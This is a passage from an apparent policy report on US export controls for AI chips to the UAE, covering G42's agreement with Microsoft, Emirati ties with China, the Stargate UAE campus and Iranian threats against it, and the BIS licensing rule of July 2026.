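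Microsoft (2024) announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 on 15 April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, received a seat on G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fortune (2024) reported that in June a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei.

The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract "between two private companies", as Microsoft (2025) describes it. Microsoft wrote it in consultation with the two governments and members of Congress. It requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers.

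If G42 breaks the contract, Microsoft has to decide whether to enforce it. Enforcing it would mean accusing a company that Microsoft partly owns and that builds its local data centres, in a country where Microsoft's actual and planned spending from 2023 to 2029 totals $15.2 billion. The US government can still refuse export licences, but that power comes from the export regulations, not the agreement.

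G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries, according to a Semafor report cited by CSIS. The ban on surveillance seems the hardest promise to verify. G42's cloud company, Core42, offers Emirati ministries encryption designed to stop foreign governments from reading their data, even if an American court orders Microsoft to hand it over. The same encryption could keep Microsoft from learning that a ministry was analysing dissidents' messages. Microsoft would know who the customer was and how much computing it used, but not necessarily what for.

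| Promise | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment | Machines in any data centre that visitors may enter | Equipment at other sites or on connected networks |
| Sell Chinese shares | The new owner, where company records or leaks reveal it | Side agreements between the old and new owners |
| Bar surveillance | Very little without usage logs | The content of encrypted work |
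| Ask before sharing with other governments | Requests that Microsoft received | Sharing that nobody asked about |
| Screen customers | Customer files, if auditors get them | The real client behind a front company |

The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre built for Microsoft and found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that its security matched ordinary American commercial standards. They could not verify G42's wider controls and doubted that commercial security would stop a determined state. The UAE government paid for some of the visitors' travel, though not for the research.

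Washington kept more leverage over G42 than Congress later kept over the UAE's conduct in Sudan, because it withheld chips while the company removed Huawei's equipment. The Biden administration licensed Microsoft to bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips into the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 for Microsoft. G42 did not receive a licence for its own chips until that November, so it still had something to lose at each stage.

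### Keeping both powers close

G42's choice was an exception to how the UAE usually deals with the United States and China. *The United Arab Emirates and Sino-American Competition* (Samaan, 2022) described the UAE's relationship with China as a way to diversify Emirati foreign policy. That relationship includes military ties. In January 2020, three Chinese navy ships spent five days at Khalifa port, north of Abu Dhabi, and their crews visited a nearby Emirati base, according to CSIS's *Dire Straits*.

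In spring 2021 US intelligence concluded that China was secretly building what looked like a military facility at the same port, where the Chinese state company COSCO helps run a container terminal. Construction stopped after American protests. The Emirati government appeared not to have known that the work was military, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Daily Alert. The UAE's embassy said the country had never had any "agreement, plan, talks or intention to host a Chinese military base".

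Leaked American documents later indicated that work had resumed by December 2022. The South China Morning Post reported that they described a walled perimeter for a storage site belonging to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The article also included the view that Washington was overestimating China's influence in the region. If the documents were right, the port is the most troubling precedent for G42, because the concession to Washington lasted only about a year.

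Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* quotes two unnamed former American officials as saying that the United States concluded in about 2020 that Chinese military personnel were at Zayed Military City in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had refused to let Americans into part of the base. The evidence is thin for such a serious claim, and the former officials would not say how US intelligence reached its conclusion or what the Chinese were doing there. The Emirati and Chinese embassies did not respond.

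Other ties to Chinese companies are public. In February 2024, two months after Xiao said that G42 could not work with both sides, the state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy use across e&'s infrastructure, including data centres. CSIS found this troubling because e& also had cloud deals with Microsoft and Amazon, and owned 40 percent of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. There is no public evidence that Huawei had access to those sites.

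The UAE joined the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China and Russia, in 2024. It never adopted the Western sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Biden officials accused it of letting Russia evade them. The UAE presents itself as neutral and has brokered prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. Its trade with Russia matters for chip export controls because a country that sanctioned goods pass through already has traders who know how to disguise a buyer.

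The US military presence in the UAE is much larger than any China is accused of having there. About 5,000 US personnel were stationed at an air base near Abu Dhabi in 2023, according to International Business Times' *Secret Construction Activity Seen At Suspected Chinese Military Site In UAE*, and Emirati troops had fought alongside Americans in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. In September 2024 the UAE became a Major Defense Partner of the United States, which opened the way to closer joint training. Two months earlier, the Emirati air force had held exercises with China's in Xinjiang.

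Saudi Arabia has also kept open the option of working with Chinese companies. CSIS lists joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. One of the former officials who spoke to Middle East Eye thought the Saudis "might be a little better" than the Emiratis. But Saudi Arabia had no equivalent of the G42 bargain, so there is less evidence to judge it by.

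### Did the chips buy alignment?

Optimists believe Abu Dhabi sided with the United States in AI to get American chips, while skeptics suspect it hid its Chinese ties and kept the option of using them.

The evidence from G42 itself favours the hopeful view. Replacing working equipment was expensive, and a G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors. In February 2026, consistent with its promise, the company presented an AI chip developed with the American firm Cerebras for its new campus. The UAE kept Huawei in its mobile networks even when its purchase of F-35s stalled partly over its ties to China, but it gave up Huawei equipment in G42's data centres to get AI chips.

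Microsoft executives predicted that the UAE would find it very hard to leave American cloud services once its ministries and companies depended on them. CSIS was sceptical, because G42 is designing its services to run on many kinds of chip. G42's alternative suppliers so far, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also American, but the same flexibility would make it easier to add Chinese chips later.

The best evidence for the suspicious view is still the transfer of shares to Lunate in 2024 and the reported resumption of work at Khalifa port. The two most alarming stories of 2025, about missile technology and Chinese soldiers, describe events of about 2020 to 2022, before G42 promised anything. They show why the United States demanded a break with China, but not whether G42 carried it out.

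Evidence from 2026 suggests that Abu Dhabi is fairly open about its other Chinese ties. In July, the month Washington lifted licence requirements for the UAE, the Emirati minister Sultan Al Jaber published an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, *A partnership through thick and thin* (2026), whose title described the relationship as "primed to grow". In October the Chinese company LinkerBot was exploring partnerships in the UAE, according to *Chinese companies seek Gulf partnerships as physical AI takes shape* (Essaid, 2026). "Physical AI" means AI that controls robots and other machines.

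Abu Dhabi seems to have made a real but narrow concession, so neither view quite fits. It appears to have sided with the United States on AI computing while keeping its ties with China in nearly every other field. Emirati officials said much the same to the CSIS researchers. One described the break with China as necessary "in that isolated part of our economy", while another called a complete break "anathema".

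Robots make that part of the economy harder to isolate, because robot makers need AI chips to train the models that control their machines. A Chinese robotics company with an Emirati partner would have an ordinary business reason to rent computing time in Abu Dhabi. The agreement with Microsoft requires G42 to check who such a customer is, but it does not bind e& or any other Emirati company that might offer to rent the computing time on the customer's behalf.

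## The Abu Dhabi AI campus: agreement, construction and Iranian attack

If G42 builds everything it has planned, most of the computing time a Chinese company might seek in Abu Dhabi would be on one campus. President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the project on 15 May 2025 as a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, the largest outside the United States. By December 2026, G42 had finished the first two buildings. In the meantime, Iran had hit other data centres in the Gulf and threatened to destroy the campus.

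### The framework of May 2025

The campus is part of the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on 10 square miles of land and several American companies would help run it. The computing power would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a data centre there to serve them without much delay.

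The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced it a week later in front of the UAE's president and Sheikh Tahnoon (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, 2025). In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. It also promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide and said the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites.

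*President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (White House, 2025) sets out the UAE's main obligation, which is to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. At the American construction costs of $10 million to $11 million per megawatt mentioned earlier, matching the full campus would cost $50 billion to $55 billion, excluding chips. But the wording is loose enough that an Emirati fund could put up a tenth of the money for a large American data centre and argue that the whole building counted.

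The reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year is not among the published terms, and accounts differ on how long it would last. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) said it would end in 2027, while a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) said it could run until 2030. Counting from 2025, the total would be 1.5 million chips by 2027 or 3 million by 2030. Another Reuters report, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL, noted that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned the allowance.

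The two governments also did not publish the rule that seems to have governed deliveries. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), the UAE has to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives. Senators later valued G42's 35,000 chips at more than $1 billion, or about $29,000 each. At that price, a full year's allowance would cost about $14 billion and require the same amount of Emirati investment. This rule is much easier to check than the UAE's wider pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, because Abu Dhabi has not divided the pledge into projects.

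The plan had at one point been to approve about 100,000 chips a year. Some American officials thought that Washington got too little in return, especially on China, for raising the number to 500,000, and that the security conditions lacked detail. In Congress, Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican on the House China committee, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any deal went ahead.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that refusing chips would push Gulf states towards China. Huawei had tried to find customers in the UAE, offering a few thousand older-generation chips and remote access to better machines in China, but by July 2025 it had attracted little interest. Sacks and his critics both used this offer as evidence. The critics' argument seems stronger, because a few thousand old chips are a poor reason to offer half a million new ones, although Huawei may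 have more to sell in later years.

### Who could switch off whom

According to Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, which were its most advanced in 2025, and Cisco provides network and security equipment. Each of these five companies controls something the others need. SoftBank is a "strategic partner", a title that does not specify its role.

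| Layer | Who controls it | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity (nuclear, solar and gas) | The Emirati authorities | Power and entry to the site |
| Buildings and cooling | G42, through Khazna | Maintenance and further space |
| Chips and network equipment | Nvidia and Cisco as suppliers | Replacements, repairs and software updates |
| Cloud service | Oracle and OpenAI | Computing time for any customer |
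| AI models | OpenAI | Access to ChatGPT and later models |
| Demand | OpenAI as main tenant; Emirati ministries and companies as users | Rent and fees |

Abu Dhabi could stop the whole site within minutes by cutting its electricity. Oracle and OpenAI could cut off a customer just as quickly from another continent. Washington's power over new chips would take much longer to have an effect.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. If ministries come to rely on it, an Emirati official who cut the power would also cut off his own government's access. OpenAI could move its work to other sites if it had spare chips there, but a ministry that had built its services around the cluster would struggle to replace it. The American companies would therefore probably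 have the stronger position in a dispute over Stargate UAE itself, although having the buildings and some of their employees in Abu Dhabi would weaken it.

If G42 runs its own chips without an American operator, no American company can switch them off. Sacks said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, which fits the reported four-fifths. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further in June 2025, telling lawmakers that allies could buy chips only if an approved American operator ran both the data centre and the cloud connected to it. Five months later his department authorised sales to G42 itself and announced no such requirement.

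### Licences, chips and the first two buildings

G42 received no licences for months after the announcement. Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its American investments before he approved the exports, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was growing frustrated, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Tom's Hardware. By October 2025 BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American companies working in the UAE, including Oracle. An American official said the licences followed concrete Emirati plans for matching investment. The delay was therefore at least partly a way to secure Emirati investment, and is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone was examining G42's security.

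Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft announced on 3 November that its shipments under the September licences would include GB300s. The evening before, CBS had broadcast an interview in which Trump said that the most advanced chips would not leave the United States. Microsoft had counted the shipments as the equivalent of 60,000 A100s, a chip that dates from 2020, so the number of GB300s would be far smaller.

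Sixteen days after Microsoft's announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised chip exports to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's allocation was about a third of what it had reportedly been promised for a single year. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington attributed the authorisation to "sustained engagement between both governments".

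The department did not publish the requirements. A Middle East Institute memo of January 2026 urged it to do so, mainly so that chip makers and builders would know what to plan for. Publication would also have helped outsiders judge compliance, since the statement does not specify whether G42 had to keep usage logs, turn away Chinese customers or only file a quarterly form.

Construction went better than the licensing. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (June 2026) still projected that the first phase would be working by the end of the year. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports Khazna's announcement that it had finished two buildings, enough for the first 200 megawatts, and was preparing for the next phase. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, dated the announcement to 8 December and added that Khazna was about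 to deliver its 100-megawatt centre in Ajman.

The two buildings were then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power supply, cooling and safety systems before customers' work begins. Khazna's announcement was the builder's own report on its progress, and a finished building may still contain no chips. With three weeks of the year left, OpenAI's target of starting in 2026 looked hard to meet.

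### From megawatts to chips

Companies seldom reveal how many chips a site will hold, but its electrical capacity allows a fair estimate. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of new computing capacity and put this at about 27,000 Nvidia chips, as reported in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Applying the same ratio to Abu Dhabi gives:

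84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

200,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 ≈ 64,000 chips in the first two buildings

5,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.6 million chips on the full campus

The chip itself draws perhaps half of the 3.1 kilowatts. The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, network switches and other equipment, and possibly to cooling.

This calculation assumes that G42 and its tenants use all the available power and fill the buildings with top-end Nvidia chips in roughly the same mix as Humain's. It also assumes that Khazna and Humain measure capacity in the same way. If Khazna's 200 megawatts had to cover cooling and Humain's 84 did not, the two Abu Dhabi buildings would hold fewer chips. If cooling took a fifth of the power, for example, they would hold about 51,000.

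Other published figures for chips per megawatt differ somewhat. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of the chips authorised in November 2025 would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, while the Middle East Institute's memo allows 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Humain's plan starts with 6,000 Blackwell chips in 14 megawatts and continues with 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips in 70 megawatts, which is fewer chips per megawatt.

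| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 200 megawatts | Chips in 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, whole plan | 3.1 | 64,000 | 1.6 million |
| Humain, Blackwell phase | 2.3 | 86,000 | 2.1 million |
| Humain, Vera Rubin phase | 3.3 | 60,000 | 1.5 million |
| Just Security | 2.9 | 70,000 | 1.8 million |
| Middle East Institute | 2.0 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |

The first two buildings could therefore hold between 60,000 and 100,000 chips, well above the 35,000 that G42 was licensed to buy in 2025. To fill them, Oracle or another American company would have to bring its own chips, or G42 would have to buy more under the looser rule of July 2026.

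The developer of OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, planned 1.2 gigawatts in eight buildings, to be completed in 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for the campus. That is about 3 kilowatts per chip, close to Humain's figure. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi have a sixth of Abilene's planned power, and the full Abu Dhabi campus would have about four times Abilene's.

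Hawkins and colleagues estimated that G42's total share would be equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about as many as a data centre that Meta was planning in Louisiana would need. G42 would have received about 300,000 chips over three years, each doing the work of several H100s. Meta later said that the Louisiana site could grow to 5 gigawatts, as large as the whole Abu Dhabi campus. So the Emirati plan, though enormous, would not give the UAE more computing power than the biggest American companies intend to have at home.

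At 3.1 kilowatts each, the reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would need about 1.6 gigawatts. Three years of imports would nearly fill the 5-gigawatt campus, which may be how negotiators chose the number. But after 19 months Khazna had finished buildings for only 200 megawatts. Even if Washington had approved every licence on the first day, the campus could have housed only a small fraction of the chips.

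Electricity could become the next limit. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Iran strikes data centres

Iran responded to the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026 by launching missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March its drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf for more than 24 hours.

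The March attacks damaged two AWS centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's centres in Bahrain again. AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Servers can be replaced fairly quickly in peacetime, so the long disruption suggests that the damage was serious or that AWS was unwilling to install new machines within range of further attacks.

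Iran then named 18 American companies as legitimate targets, including Microsoft and Nvidia. On 3 April the military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video about Stargate UAE, which showed the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" over a satellite image of the site. The Next Web (2026) described this as the first time Iran's Revolutionary Guard had singled out a specific installation.

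Zolfaghari said that if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants, Iran would attack energy and communications infrastructure in Israel and similar companies in the region with American shareholders. They would face "complete and utter annihilation", in the translation in w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. The video was therefore aimed at Washington at least as much as at Abu Dhabi. Iran was trying to use an American company's project in a third country to limit what the United States would bomb.

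It also revealed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which had not been public knowledge. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. American troops are stationed at the base, and Iran attacked it during the war. Air defences around the base might help protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the runway could also miss and hit a data centre.

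Published accounts of the war describe no hit on the campus. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that work continued after the state-backed builders took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting. Just Security reported in July that satellite images showed construction progressing, but that the war had almost certainly slowed it. Two buildings were complete by December, which suggests that any delay to the first phase was modest.

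### Spreading out and digging in

Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising its plans. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. The first phase near Al Dhafra would go ahead with some added protection from air attack, and the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably go elsewhere.

Officials were also considering underground buildings. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains, which the UAE has in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three of the sources said the redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles, along with jamming equipment. Blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems were also likely. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or what it would cost.

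G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI reported "good progress". G42's statement did not deny the sources' account and is compatible with nearly all of it, since the first phase could go ahead on schedule while officials revised the plans for the rest.

Dispersing the project would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training very large models. Chatbots and government services can run from many medium-sized sites, and a failure at one doesn't have to stop the others. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually. Developers can split a training run across several sites, but they need fast fibre links between them and may lose some speed. If the UAE ends up with 200-megawatt sites scattered across seven emirates, it will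 find it harder to compete for the largest training runs than it would have with a single campus.

Protection also reduces the Gulf's advantage in speed. A Just Security article cites a model that two of its writers built. In the model, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. The model then adds a six-month delay for the UAE site, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computers, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. On those assumptions, an American site gives the better return. At that rate, insurance on the $30 billion first phase would cost $150 million a year. The result depends on the war continuing, and a lasting peace could restore some of the Gulf's advantage.

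### American chips within range of Iranian missiles

Companies choosing a host state usually ask about electricity, law and taxes, but Amazon's experience suggests that they should also ask whom the host might fight or help others fight. Iran's attacks followed from American and Israeli decisions as well as from the UAE's hosting of American troops, so a host that behaved well abroad could have suffered the same damage. But the UAE also has its own enemies, including the Houthis, who have already attacked Abu Dhabi once.

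The damage left people in the Gulf unable to pay for things, because their banks had put essential systems in AWS buildings. If Stargate UAE comes to serve every Emirati ministry, a successful strike could interrupt much of the government's work, unless the ministries pay for spare capacity in another country.

The chips do give Washington an interest in defending the UAE, and their value gives an idea of how large that interest is. At $29,000 each, 64,000 chips are worth about $1.9 billion, and 1.6 million would be worth about $46 billion. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia would probably all lobby for air defences around them.

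The war showed that this interest does little to deter an attack. Neither Amazon's buildings nor thousands of American troops stopped Iran from firing at the UAE. Interceptor missiles are also scarce in a long war, and commanders would have to choose between defending a data centre and defending a desalination plant that supplies a city's drinking water.

The same interest could make the United States even slower to punish the UAE. If inspectors found during a war that G42 had given a banned customer access, Washington might have to shut down computers that American companies relied on while US forces were protecting the site.

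Dispersal would also make the computing sites harder to inspect. Suppose the UAE spread 4 gigawatts over 20 sites of 200 megawatts each, and auditors visited five of them at random each year. If one site held unauthorised machines, the auditors would have a one-in-four chance of visiting it that year. On a single campus, they could see many more buildings in one trip and watch deliveries at a few gates. Dispersal matters less for checks on remote customers, because auditors can read usage logs from anywhere if the operator hands them over.

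Putting data centres underground would also hide them from satellites, which provided the best independent evidence that work on Stargate UAE was continuing during the war. Analysts could probably still find a large buried site, because it would need power lines and would have to release nearly all the electricity it used as heat, but they would have much more trouble judging how full it was.

The mountain sites should concern inspectors most. Abu Dhabi has already kept American officials out of part of Zayed Military City, according to former officials. If commercial chips were housed in the same mountain as the Emirati military's data, the authorities would have a defensible reason to refuse an inspection, whether or not they had anything to hide.

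## The US rule of July 2026 that lifted licences for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring licences for the chips G42 wants for the Abu Dhabi campus. It had licensed G42's first 35,000 chips eight months earlier, and the first batch arrived in May, according to 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. American officials therefore had about two months to watch how G42 handled its own shipments before they stopped reviewing new ones.

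Legally, the rule only widened access to licence exceptions, and only for recipients that BIS approves by name. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's briefing, corrected the many news reports that military goods, satellites and AI hardware could now go to the UAE licence-free. But BIS has already approved the Emirati government, G42 and eight big American technology companies, and these approvals probably cover most of the country's demand for advanced chips.

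### From group D to group A

BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) to A:5, which includes close partners such as South Korea and many European states. Under the old listings, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati defence trade show. Extra restrictions also applied to goods for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. BIS lifted both limits but took nothing off the control list, so an exporter with a controlled item must still find an exception that fits or apply for a licence.

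The main benefit of A:5 is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets exporters ship many sensitive goods, including some military and space equipment, without an individual licence if they meet paperwork and record-keeping conditions. For shipments to the UAE, exporters can use STA only when the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved names, Supplement No. 8. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that the change covers only the Commerce Department's regulations. The State Department licenses fighter jets, missiles and most other weapons under its own rules.

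Moving the UAE to A:5 would normally have lifted the licence requirement for its chip imports too, because BIS was enforcing that requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS therefore kept a separate requirement for the UAE. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, for less powerful AI chips BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation, but for the most powerful ones it only said in the rule's preamble that it would keep enforcing a worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. The control on the most powerful chips therefore had the weaker legal basis, since BIS could have dropped it by announcing a new enforcement policy.

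### Who can buy without a licence

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Does not apply |
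| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations and government contractors | Licence | No | Does not apply |

The approval for government agencies is the broadest part of the rule. It has no end date, no limit on quantity and no restriction on where an agency may install its chips. The defence ministry could put a cluster inside Zayed Military City, where the UAE has reportedly kept Americans out of one area. The interior ministry could run its own chips outside the Microsoft agreement, under which G42 promised not to use Microsoft's technology for surveillance. The approval does not cover state-owned companies, so the telecoms group e& still needs licences.

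G42 and Core42 received approval for chips but not for STA, so G42 could buy chips without a licence but still need one for some of the security cameras at the campus. BIS gave thermal imaging cameras as an example of the security equipment that American companies can now bring in under STA.

The list also does not name Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centres. BIS extended the American companies' approvals to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology. A careful exporter would probably insist that G42 or Core42, not Khazna, take delivery of the chips.

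BIS promised in a single sentence to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this promise is in the preamble but not the regulation, so every transaction still needs its own review. The promise is still unusual because BIS made it before seeing what MGX wanted to buy. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reported that MGX had used the Trump family's stablecoin for its investment in Binance, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren had called on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about the rule.

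The restrictions in part 744 of the export regulations still apply after approval. They cover dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons, and dangerous users, such as companies on the Entity List. An exporter who knows that G42 will pass chips to one of these users therefore needs a licence.

### How a company joins the list

A company that wants approval asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and decide within 30 days whether to approve the company for chips, STA or both. BIS then has five days to tell the company. The secretary assesses American security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record". The rule sets no minimum security standard, whereas the Diffusion Rule required approved operators to meet FedRAMP High.

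In the usual review, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to respond to a licence application, and the whole process, including any appeal to the president, should end within 90 days.

The new procedure gives Defense and Energy no formal role, and the commerce secretary can overrule the two officials he consults, the secretary of state and the national security adviser. In May 2025 Trump made Marco Rubio, already secretary of state, acting national security adviser, and as long as one person holds both jobs, the commerce secretary has only one colleague to consult. The Pentagon's absence matters because some of its officials doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, as Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025) reported. They could have opposed a licence for G42 through the committees, but they have no right to contest a listing.

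The new procedure is faster, which matters after months of delay over the first licences, and it makes the names of approved companies public, unlike most licence applications. But a licence usually covers a stated quantity for a stated purpose, whereas an approved company can keep ordering for as long as its approval lasts.

A place on the list can also make it easier for a company to invest in the United States. Foreign investors in some American technology companies must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for security risks, but eligibility for STA can remove that duty. Morgan Lewis thinks only the Emirati government benefits so far, because G42 and Core42 are not approved for STA. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, expect companies that join the list later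 to face fewer mandatory filings.

### Two orders under the rule

Suppose G42 orders 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the campus in January 2027, for roughly $290 million. The chips are on the control list and the UAE is still subject to a licence requirement, so the exporter checks Supplement No. 8, which lists G42 as approved for chips. If G42 or Core42 is the only end user, no licence is necessary. The exporter then checks the part 744 restrictions, files the shipment in the government's export database and sends the chips. No official has to approve the order, ask about G42's customers or check whether Abu Dhabi has made a matching investment. If G42 placed the same order in May 2027, after its approval had lapsed, the exporter would need a licence.

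Suppose that in August 2026 an unlisted cloud company in Dubai orders 1,000 H100s because a robotics company headquartered in Shenzhen needs computing power.

1. The exporter needs a licence because the Dubai company is not on the list. This would be true even if all its customers were Emirati hospitals.
2. If the Dubai company plans to hand the chips to the Shenzhen company's local subsidiary, the exporter also needs a licence because of the subsidiary's Chinese parent. Some exporters had thought this requirement lapsed in 2025, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
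3. If the Dubai company keeps the chips and rents them out, the exporter has faced a further test since 19 November 2026. It needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies from China or other embargoed states with more than 12 million units of processing performance, as Morrison Foerster explain. At about 15,800 units each, 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million. The threshold is about 760 H100s.

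The second and third tests would apply to G42 as well, since they belong to part 744. But officials would see the Dubai company's order before any chip shipped, and they could ask who the customer was. With G42, the exporter has to spot the Chinese customer, and it loses the sale if it refuses the order. The law discourages wilful blindness, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that someone will break the rules, but it offers less protection against a well-disguised customer.

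A joint venture would be harder to classify, because a business with its headquarters in Dubai might not count as Chinese even if a Chinese company on the Entity List owned half of it. A BIS rule of September 2025 would have applied the restrictions on listed companies to such affiliates. BIS suspended the rule that November, and a year later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

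### The April 2027 deadline

G42's and Core42's approval ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS wrote in the preamble that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for fresh approval. They would use the same 30-day procedure as any new applicant. Under the regulation itself, however, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS could therefore extend it without a change of ownership. G42 would be wise to get a notice even if it became a U.S. company.

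Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could mean registering in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling most of the shares. For Chinese companies, BIS looks at where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If BIS applied that test to G42, selling 51 percent of the shares to a dozen unconnected American funds might not be enough, because no single fund would be G42's parent.

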